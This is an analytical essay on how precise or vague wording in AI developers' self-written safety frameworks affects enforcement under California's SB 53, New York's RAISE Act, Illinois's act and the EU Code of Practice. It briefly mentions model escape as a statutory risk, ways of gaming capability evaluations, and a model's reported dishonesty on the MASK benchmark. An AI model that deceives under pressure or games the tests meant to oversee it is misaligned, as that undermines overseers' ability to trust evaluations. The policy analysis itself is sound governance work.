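# Vague wording in AI safety frameworks that developers write themselves and the law enforces

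## How self-written safety frameworks became legally binding

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it assesses the models' catastrophic risks and what it will do to limit them. Developers write these documents themselves, and when the first ones appeared in 2023, no AI-specific law penalized a developer for breaking them. California, New York and Illinois have since each enacted a statute that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks (an adherence duty), and the European Union has linked a similar document to the obligations in its AI Act. A state attorney general may now judge a company's conduct against the text of its framework, so how precisely that text is worded can affect the result in court.

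### What a framework contains

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar contents. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, released a template that shows the usual parts. In it, the developer identifies the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, analyses them, decides how much risk it will accept, and describes its safeguards and how it will check that they work.

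A framework usually centres on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a pathogen. Before release, the developer runs tests, called evaluations, to see how close the model is to the threshold. The framework pairs the threshold with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if a model reaches it. The step may be to filter out dangerous requests, tighten security around the model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy), or halt training or release. The rest of the document covers who inside the company decides, when outsiders take part, and how the text itself can change.

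### From voluntary policies to a statute

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the commitments set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which turned the practice of a few firms into an international promise. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, and more had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to name the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. The strictest promise, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, was to "not develop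 or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that exceeded its own thresholds would not have broken any law.

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required the ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training began, and annual outside audits. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and a new bill, SB 53, took up its recommendations.

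According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025, amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed the new bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

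### What SB 53 requires

The adherence duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

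The central duty in California's SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds and how it assesses them, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally.

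The developer has three further duties. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

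A developer that breaches any of these duties, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the act protects them from retaliation if they do.

SB 53 leaves developers a great deal of discretion over the ten topics. A framework has to describe how the developer *approaches* each one, and the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". The act does not specify any test that a developer must run, any level of ability that is too dangerous to release or any minimum safeguard. It also does not say how much description is enough, so a framework that left out cybersecurity would fail to comply, but one with three cautious sentences on it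 might well pass. A developer has to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it does not need anyone's approval, and the new version does not have to be as strict as the old one.

This fits poorly with the findings at the start of the act, where the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because the voluntary documents had been uneven. The operative sections require developers to have a framework and follow it. A developer that promises little and does exactly that has met the duty to follow its framework. Other law, such as negligence law, may still apply to the developer, because the duties in SB 53 add to existing ones.

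### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum noted at the time. This would have limited developers' conduct regardless of what their own safety frameworks promised. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) removed the prohibition and replaced the act's text with one close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

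The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from SB 53 in two ways that bear on wording. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make regulations, which could in principle specify how much detail is enough. Two New York State Senate bills would go further. One would direct the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The other would have outside verifiers report each year on whether a developer complied with its framework, and on where the document needs "additional clarity and detail in order to better assess compliance". Both bills make sense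 only if the current law allows frameworks that are too thin to check.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The act's main novelty, an annual audit by an independent third party, is also required from that date. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted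 copy of the report. Penalties match New York's, and again only the Attorney General can sue.

An audit makes it harder for a developer to hide a departure from its framework, but does much less about a framework whose promises are hard to break. The auditor checks compliance with the act, which for most purposes means compliance with the developer's own text. The recommendations the act calls for cover how to improve compliance with the requirements, not how demanding the framework's promises should be.

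The EU's AI Act itself places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including powers to demand information, gain access to models and recall them.

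A signatory to the Code commits to create and implement a "state-of-the-art" framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it, specify criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A provider could therefore follow its framework fully and still fall short of the law, a possibility that the American statutes' duties to follow a framework do not provide for. But the European standard for a framework's content is open-ended. Safeguards must be "appropriate" and cybersecurity "adequate". The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures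 will often require "at least the state of the art", which someone will have to define later.

### One clause in three versions

A single safeguard clause, invented here for a model that might help untrained people make a biological weapon, shows how much the choice of words matters. "Uplift" is the field's word for how much more people can do with a model than without it.

- Numerical clause: "If novices using the model score at least 20 percentage points higher on the Pathogen Protocol Test than novices using only a search engine, we will pause deployment until our enhanced safeguards are in place."
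- "Significant uplift" clause: "If the model gives novices significant uplift in making a biological weapon, we will pause deployment until our enhanced safeguards are in place."
- "May consider" clause: "If we determine that the model may give novices significant uplift in making a biological weapon, we may consider pausing deployment as appropriate."

Suppose the developer runs the test, finds a gap of 24 points, and releases the model to the public without the enhanced safeguards. The Attorney General sues the developer for failing to comply with the framework.

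Under the numerical clause, the court needs the test records and the release date. It may have to decide whether the developer ran the test as described, but once the facts are established, the developer loses. Wording of this kind is a rule, which means it fixes in advance what is required, so a court needs only facts to apply it. The court does not consider whether the model was dangerous, so a gap of 19 points would not have been a breach even if every expert in the case had thought the model was dangerous.

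The "significant uplift" clause is a standard, meaning that someone must decide what it requires when applying it. "Reasonable" and "appropriate" work the same way. The court has to decide how much uplift is significant, and then whether a 24-point gap on one test shows that much uplift in making an actual weapon. The developer's experts might testify that the test omits the hardest steps, such as obtaining the materials. The state's experts might reply that the company's own staff treated a smaller gap as alarming in an earlier model. Either side could win, and a lawyer advising the company before release could not have confidently predicted which.

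The "may consider" clause gives a court little to check. The court can ask whether the developer ever determined that the model might give significant uplift. If it never did, the condition was not met. If it did, the court can ask whether anyone considered a pause, and the minutes of one meeting would probably be enough to answer that. Releasing the model would not breach the clause. Discretionary wording lets the developer decide whether a condition is met or what follows from it, and this clause does both. The Attorney General would have a better chance under the separate ban on misleading statements if the company had told the public that it considered a pause when it had not.

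Wording is vague when it has borderline cases and ambiguous when it has two or more separate readings, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. "Significant" is vague: a jump in novices' success rate from 1% to 60% is clearly significant and a jump from 1% to 1.1% clearly is not, but careful people will disagree about some cases in between even when they have all the facts. "Deployment" may be ambiguous in all three versions. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but a framework that does not adopt that definition might also mean use by the company's own staff. A court can resolve that ambiguity by picking one reading, but it cannot resolve the vagueness of "significant" as easily, because ruling that a 24-point increase is significant would not settle whether a 15-point increase is.

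These categories overlap. Most standards are vague, and even the numerical clause is partly vague, since a second-year biology student may or may not be a "novice". Discretion differs from vagueness because it concerns who decides. The clause "If the gap reaches 20 points, the chief executive may pause deployment" has a quite precise trigger but doesn't require anyone to act. If a framework says only "significant uplift", a judge ultimately decides what the phrase means, but adding "if we determine" leaves most of that decision to the company.

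Views differ on why a developer under an adherence duty would write "significant uplift" or "may consider" where it could have written a number. One view is that vague wording is efficient, because nobody yet knows enough about what AI models can do, or how to measure it, to make precise promises worthwhile. Another is that vague wording helps the developer evade liability, because it can take credit for having a framework while promising little that a court could enforce. A third is that the wording is secondary, because developers keep their word to protect their future dealings with governments, customers and employees, not to avoid lawsuits.

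## The case that precise wording costs more than it is worth

A precise promise takes work to write. Before a developer can put "20 percentage points on the Pathogen Protocol Test" into its safety framework, someone has to design the test, find out how novices score without the model, and defend 20 points against colleagues who wanted 10 or 40. A developer that writes "significant uplift" skips most of that work, but every later decision takes longer because staff, and perhaps eventually a court, must work out what "significant" means for the model in question. Economists and legal scholars have studied this trade-off for about fifty years, first in legislation and then in private contracts. Their work offers the best defence of vague wording because it explains why people with no wish to escape their obligations would still choose it.

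### Costs of writing and costs of applying

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analyzed how precise a law should be in terms of total cost. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Legislators have to do research before they can set the speed limit, but a court can then apply it with a radar reading. The duty of care is quick to enact, but courts later have to decide what it requires in each accident case. According to Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Ehrlich and Posner expected rules to be more common where conduct varies little from case to case, and warned that detailed rules go out of date when circumstances change.

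Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever judges their conduct decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to create, but standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people trying to find out in advance what the law expects of them. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to act in line with a rule when they can learn cheaply what it requires. An engineer at an AI company who can compare a test score with a number in the framework knows whether a release can go ahead. If the framework uses the word "significant" instead, the engineer has to ask a lawyer, who may also be unsure.

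### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing a capability threshold as a rule takes a developer 5 units of effort and writing it as a standard takes none. Each decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold then takes 0.2 units under the rule and 1 under the standard. After *n* decisions, the rule has taken 5 + 0.2*n* units in total and the standard has taken *n*. These totals are equal at *n* = 6.25, so the rule takes less total effort from the seventh decision onward.

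| Decisions made before the threshold is obsolete | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 12 |

A threshold can become obsolete because every new model passes the test behind it, or because people start using models in a way the test never covered. If that happens after four decisions, the threshold will have cost 5.8 and the standard 4. Replacing the threshold does not make it less costly than the standard, since each new one costs another 5. Over twelve decisions, three successive thresholds would cost 17.4 and the standard 12. The comparison therefore depends on how many decisions a developer makes during the life of one threshold, rather than on the total number it makes.

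Frequent model releases favor a rule over a standard only if the rule's threshold lasts long enough. A company that releases a model every two months faces the same question six times a year. If its threshold stays useful for one year, the standard costs very slightly less. If the threshold lasts eighteen months, the rule costs 6.8 and the standard costs 9. But the fast development behind frequent releases also makes thresholds obsolete sooner. If a company doubles its rate of release and this halves the life of its tests, it makes the same number of decisions per threshold and gains nothing from the extra releases.

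Fon and Parisi built a model that contains both effects. A lawmaker chooses a level of specificity, *s*, to make the following as large as possible:

*N* × *V*(*s*) − *F*(*s*) − *N* × *C*(*s*)

Here *N* is how often people apply the law, *V* is its value each time, *F* is the one-off cost of writing it, and *C* is the cost of judging each case. More detail raises *V* and lowers *C*, but it also raises *F*. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the cost of writing the next detail equals its gain per case multiplied by *N*. Law should therefore be more specific when people use it more often, and less specific when the world changes faster, because change reduces the value of each extra detail. Fon and Parisi found that the net effect is generally unknown when frequency of use and pace of change rise together, as they have in frontier AI.

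Whether precise wording is worth the effort probably depends on the part of the framework. A threshold tied to a particular biology test may last for two or three models. A promise to publish test results before release, or to name the executive who signs off, still applies when models improve, and takes little effort to write precisely. The calculation also depends on what counts as a decision. Because SB 53 also covers internal use, a company may have to judge a model before its staff use it and again before the public does. A company that judged each of six models twice would pass the break-even point in a little over six months.

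Self-written frameworks also lose a saving that Ehrlich, Posner and Kaplow assumed. A legislature pays once for a speed limit that governs millions of drivers, whereas each AI company pays for a threshold that governs only itself. If five developers shared the cost of one threshold, each would pay 1 instead of 5, and the rule would be cheaper for all of them from their second decision. Part of the cost of precision therefore comes from having every company write its own document, and an industry body or regulator could remove that part by writing common thresholds.

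### Why commercial parties agree to vague terms

Legislators may choose vague standards for political reasons, such as making a text easier to pass. Commercial contracts are cleaner evidence of whether precise wording is worthwhile, because the people who sign them have their own money at stake. In *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*, Triantis (2002) observed that these contracts are full of phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonableness". He called this puzzling because such phrases invite litigation, and businesses supposedly dislike its cost and risk.

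In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), Scott and Triantis argued that ordinary contracts combine precise terms with vague ones because sensible parties try to divide their spending between drafting and enforcement in the way that gives them the best incentives for the total expense. Economists had tended to look at only one of these expenses and assume that the other was zero.

Their account depends on what they call proxies, the facts a court uses to decide whether someone has done what a contract requires. If the contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have chosen the proxy themselves, and the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", weight is one of several possible proxies. Each side proposes the facts that suit it, and the court decides which are relevant and how much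 each one counts.

In the clauses about biological weapons, the 20-point gap is a proxy that the developer picks in advance, while "significant uplift" leaves a court to choose the proxies later. Whether to leave the choice until later depends on who will know more. The drafters may know things a court never will, but the court will know how events turned out. Scott and Triantis concluded that precise terms suit proxies that will stay accurate whatever happens, while vague terms suit those whose accuracy depends on later events. A developer that doesn't know how the next generation of models could help an attacker has a fair reason to leave the proxy for biological uplift open, but much less reason to leave open its deadline for reporting an incident.

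Most back-end spending may also never be needed. Parties pay to settle the meaning of a vague term only for the situation that actually arises, and they may avoid even that if they compromise. A developer that writes detailed thresholds for ten dangers pays for all ten, including those its models never come near. If it writes standards instead, it faces expensive arguments only over the dangers that a model gets close to. Litigation costs can even be useful in themselves, because they discourage weak claims.

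A framework can also combine precise and vague wording. A developer might promise to pause if a model gives novices "significant uplift, including any gap of 20 points or more on the Pathogen Protocol Test". Outsiders can then check whether the gap reaches 20 points, and the broader phrase still covers dangers that the test misses. This greatly weakens the objection that a precise threshold would be too narrow, though somebody still has to pay for the test.

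### Incomplete contracts and what courts cannot check

A perfect contract would state what each party must do in every possible future. Real ones are incomplete contracts, which leave out some situations or treat different situations alike. The numerical clause is precise but still incomplete, because it requires the same response to a gap of 21 points as to a gap of 80, which calls for far more alarm.

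Drafting costs are one reason for leaving gaps. Another is that some things are not verifiable, meaning that the parties know them but neither could prove them to a court at a reasonable cost. Triantis took an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who explained why his contract with Oxford University Press tied his royalties to his book's sales and not its quality. Anyone could read the book and form a view, but neither side could easily have proved in court whether it met a set standard. Similarly, an AI company can fairly easily prove how many hours its staff spent testing a model, but not how hard they tried to find something wrong with it.

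Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argued in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that it is often a mistake for a contract to specify everything a court can check. They showed that when some aspects of performance are unverifiable, it can be best to leave others unspecified too, even though a court could enforce them. The intuition, as Rasmusen described it in a paper on why contracts are incomplete, is that an open term gives one party a threat to use if the other behaves badly.

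An invented contract shows how the threat works. An AI company hires an outside laboratory to test its models this year and next. Careful testing costs the laboratory 10 more than careless testing. The company can tell from the results whether the testing was careful, but it couldn't prove this in court. The laboratory makes a profit of 30 a year before the extra cost of careful testing.

Suppose the contract fixes the second year's work at 100 hours. A court can count hours, so the term is easy to enforce. But the laboratory will get the second year's 30 whatever it does, and it saves 10 by being careless in the first year. Now suppose the contract lets the company choose the second year's hours, and the company will order 100 if the first year's testing was good and none if it was poor. Carelessness still saves the laboratory 10, but it now loses the 30. The laboratory therefore takes care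 because the contract leaves out a term that a court could have enforced perfectly.

The example works only if the company can see the quality of the work, chooses after seeing it, and prefers to cancel when the work is bad. If the company would order the same hours however bad the work is, the laboratory has nothing to fear.

Safety frameworks rarely fit this pattern, because their open terms give discretion to the wrong party. In the example, the laboratory's care is hard to prove and the company holds the discretion. A developer that writes that it "may consider pausing deployment" gives the discretion to itself, although its own care is hard to prove, so the open term does not deter carelessness. Bernheim and Whinston's result would apply more directly to frameworks if the developer's obligations were firm and a customer or regulator kept some freedom over how to respond to careless testing.

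### When developers aim at the measure

A related argument applies more easily to safety frameworks. If someone has several tasks and a contract rewards only the measurable one, they shift effort to that task from the others. Rasmusen gave the case of a salesman whose contract requires 40 hours a week and pays him according to his sales. He could also help other salesmen, which neither his employer nor a court can observe, but he will spend no time on it. A contract that didn't tie pay to sales might be better, even though sales are easy to count. Triantis added that this is plausible only if the worker had some other reason to do the unmeasured task, such as personal satisfaction or reputation. Without such a reason, the salesman wouldn't help his colleagues even if his pay didn't depend on sales.

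Something similar can happen with a safety threshold. Staff who might have looked widely for dangerous behaviour will concentrate on the behaviour that decides whether they can release the model. Developers also have easier ways to pass the test. They can train the model on similar questions, add an instruction during the test telling it to behave well, or set the passing score low enough at the start that the model needs little change.

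xAI, which makes the Grok models, put a numerical threshold of this kind in its framework. It made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a condition of deployment. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to do so. The reported rate for Grok Code Fast 1, a model built for programming, was 71.9%, well above the line, and xAI released it. For Grok 4.1 Thinking the reported rate was 49%.

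A company that worked on the measure until its model passed would probably end up with a score like 49%. A company that did not might get the same score by chance, and the score alone does not show which happened. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error near the middle of the scale is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scores 49% may be no more honest than one that scores 50.5%. A precise threshold can also be lenient. This one let through a model that was dishonest in nearly half of the test's cases.

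The case of Grok Code Fast 1 supports precise wording. A lawyer for a company in xAI's position could say that a dishonesty threshold makes little sense for a programming tool, and might be right about the risk. But anyone could compare the model's 71.9% dishonesty rate with the 50% threshold and ask for that explanation. Had the framework required only an "acceptably low" rate, the company could have called 71.9% acceptable for a coding model, and outsiders would have had no agreed limit to hold it to. Gaming is a real drawback of precise thresholds, but outsiders can see that a developer has missed or narrowly met a threshold only if the developer has published a number.

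### Starting with principles and moving to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to frontier AI regulation. Their "principles" are broad standards, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. A specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. They argued that rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They also argued that principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

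Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, with regulators closely watching how they do so, and that regulation should probably become more rule-based over time. Their stated assumptions were that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also urged governments to build up their regulators' expertise quickly. Without that expertise, no one competent is available to apply the principles, and the effort saved in drafting them brings very little benefit later.

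Legislators have since adopted parts of this programme. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the whole, since it pairs words such as "appropriate" with an AI Office that receives the developers' reports. California adopted the flexible wording without the close supervision, and its law, SB 53, sets no general principle of safe development for a regulator to interpret. New York's pending bill on minimum standards would move the state from principles towards rules.

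Regulators who write those rules will depend on developers for much of the information they need. *General and Specific Legal Rules* modelled this situation. A rule tailored to one activity lets the regulator use detailed knowledge of it, but the regulated parties usually supply that knowledge and can shape the rule to suit themselves. The public is sometimes better off if the regulator must use a single rule for several activities. A single threshold for all developers might therefore be the better choice, even if it is cruder than one fitted to each company's models.

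### A framework has only one author

All of this work assumes that whoever chooses the wording cares about the total cost. Kaplow's lawmaker chooses between rules and standards for the benefit of society. In a contract, two parties bargain, and each can refuse a term that harms it. Scott and Triantis relied on this explicitly. They noted that legislatures have trouble choosing efficiently, but were more confident about commercial contracts because each side has its own lawyer. A developer writes its safety framework alone and has an interest in the result. Neither the people a catastrophe would harm nor the Attorney General who will have to enforce the text has a lawyer involved in the drafting.

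The break-even example shows how much this can matter, even if the developer never thinks about liability. Suppose a threshold lasts for nine decisions. The rule costs 6.8 in total and the standard costs 9, so the rule is efficient. Now suppose the developer pays the whole cost of writing but only half the cost of judging, because courts, officials and outside experts bear the rest. The developer then pays 5.9 under the rule and 4.5 under the standard, so it chooses the standard. Its break-even point rises from 6.25 decisions to 12.5. The public also bears most of the harm if a vague threshold lets a dangerous model through, which would widen the gap between the developer's break-even point and the efficient one.

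Other defenders of open wording have limited their claims in ways that exclude safety frameworks. *Constructive Ambiguity* (Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, 2015) argues that loose terms can make contracts cheaper to negotiate and more adaptable, especially when the contract lasts a long time and the market is uncertain. Those conditions fit AI development well. But the paper confines its analysis to sophisticated parties of roughly equal bargaining power and excludes standard-form contracts, which one side writes and the other accepts. A framework is closer to a standard form than to a negotiated licence. The paper also argues that ambiguity is generally unwarranted in the core of a transaction and more often efficient at its edges. The core of a safety framework is the capability threshold and what the developer will do when a model reaches it.

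In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) advises contract drafters to consider strategic advantage before efficiency. They should first ask whether a vague term would provide a material strategic advantage and, if it would, use it without going on to consider transaction costs or whether the provision is central. Thomas also recommends vague wording where a precise term would let the other party get round it. In an AI safety framework, the developer writes the threshold and is also the party best placed to get round it.

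These objections don't show that any particular developer chose vague wording for selfish reasons, because precision has real costs and a conscientious author with the same knowledge might also write "significant uplift". But when both sides of a commercial contract agree to a vague term, their agreement is some evidence that the term served them both. The objections rule out the same inference for safety frameworks.

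Some wording is also hard to explain by drafting costs. Sanga, in a paper that tests Bernheim and Whinston's hypothesis, pointed out that theories based on the cost of writing a complete contract fail to explain contracts that conspicuously omit terms or give one side too much discretion. The expense of designing and defending a test can explain why a developer writes "significant uplift" in a framework instead of a number, but not why it writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause", because the two take the same effort to write. A developer that prefers "may" needs a different defence, such as the value of keeping its choice open until it knows more.

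## The case for leaving capability thresholds open while tests are immature

Someone who expects to know more next year has a reason to delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Economists call the gain from waiting option value, and it gives a developer a defence of "we may consider pausing" that does not depend on drafting costs. The developer does not yet know at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, so a firm promise might commit it to the wrong action, and it expects better tests to show which action is right.

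### The value of waiting

The idea entered environmental economics in 1974 through Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restated the model as a choice about a tract of land. The owner can develop the land this year, which cannot be undone, or wait until next year and choose after learning what the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

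Suppose, with invented numbers, that undeveloped land will be worth 30 next year, while developed land will be worth either 100 or −60, with equal probability. Development is worth 20 on average, so an owner who had to decide now would preserve the land and get 30. An owner who waits for the news gets 100 half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 65. Option value is the difference, 35. With *D* for next year's value of the developed land and *P* for its value if preserved, the formula is:

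E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because the owner can ignore useless information, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. It also changes what the owner should do this year. An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would develop the land for any extra first-year profit above 10, while one who took it into account would require more than 45.

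In their 1994 book on investment, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to a firm that can build a factory now, at a cost it cannot recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Even if the factory would be profitable on average, waiting may be worthwhile because the firm can decide not to build if the price falls. Fisher argued that the two models are equivalent and that, in both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker will learn by waiting and can still act on the information.

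Parisi and colleagues applied the idea to legislation in a 2004 model. As Fagan and Khan summarize it, lawmakers delay a rule under four conditions: the resources spent making it cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be more valuable later, and it would do little good in the short term. The last condition was fairly true in 2023, when the first safety frameworks appeared and language models were mostly chat programs. It is much less true of cyberattacks in 2026, now that OpenAI has placed a model at the highest danger level in its framework.

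Vague wording lets an author publish a rule now and settle the details later. Obidzinski (2016), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treated a law's lack of precision as flexibility that adds to its value. Lawmakers in a fast-moving field gain information by delaying, but they need less delay if the text is less precise. A developer that doubts its tests could likewise publish "significant uplift" as its threshold this year and replace it with a number when it has one. It could not simply wait under California's SB 53, which requires it to publish a framework.

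### A threshold of 50 or 80

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of either 50 or 80 on some test, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. If the developer sets its threshold at 50 and the model only becomes dangerous at 80, unneeded safeguards and delays cause a loss of 40. If it sets the threshold at 80 and the model becomes dangerous at 50, it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, for a loss of 100. A correct threshold causes no loss. The expected loss is therefore 20 for a threshold of 50 and 50 for a threshold of 80, so the best number to fix today is 50.

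Suppose that the framework leaves the number open and that tests mature before any model scores 50. A developer that acts on what it learns will always choose correctly, which saves the whole 20. But the developer earns money by releasing models, so it may ignore bad news. Let *b* be the probability that it does. If the true number is 50, the developer causes the loss of 100 with probability *b*, so the expected cost of the open clause is 50*b*. That is less than 20 only if *b* is below 0.4, which is the wasted cost divided by the harm, 40/100.

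Tests may also fail to mature in time. A careful developer would then fall back on 50, with an expected loss of 20, while a biased one would choose 80, with an expected loss of 50. If the same bias *b* applies here, the expected loss is 20 + 30*b*. When tests mature half the time, the open clause's expected loss is half of 50*b* plus half of 20 + 30*b*, or 10 + 40*b*. This is now lower than the fixed threshold's expected loss of 20 only if *b* is below 0.25.

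| Chance that tests mature in time | Expected cost of the open clause | Open clause is cheaper if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50*b* | 0.40 |
| 50% | 10 + 40*b* | 0.25 |
| 25% | 15 + 35*b* | 0.14 |
| 0% | 20 + 30*b* | never cheaper |

Poor tests support the case for open wording only if they will soon improve. The less likely they are to improve, the more trustworthy the developer has to be for open wording to be justified.

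The comparison favors the fixed threshold by assuming that the developer obeys it perfectly. But the developer also runs the test, and can question the model half-heartedly or explain away a score of 52. If it evaded a fixed threshold exactly as often as it ignored bad news under an open clause, the loss under the fixed threshold would also be 20 + 30*b*. The open clause would then have the lower loss at every value of *b* below 1, provided the tests had some chance of maturing. The case for a fixed threshold therefore depends on its being harder to evade than an open clause. An adherence duty is one reason to think that it is, since a court can compare a score with 50.

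### How mature the tests are

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set precise requirements that did not fit its tests well. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls it found after a year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and says the extra time produced better results. The policy also mentioned a "6x" buffer, a margin for how far developers could scale up a model between tests, but Anthropic's techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The next version extended the testing interval to six months.

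In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third level of safeguards in the company's policy. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. These results did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. The company also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold.

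Nine months later Anthropic still had no firm answer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. The company's models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company had similar difficulty judging whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

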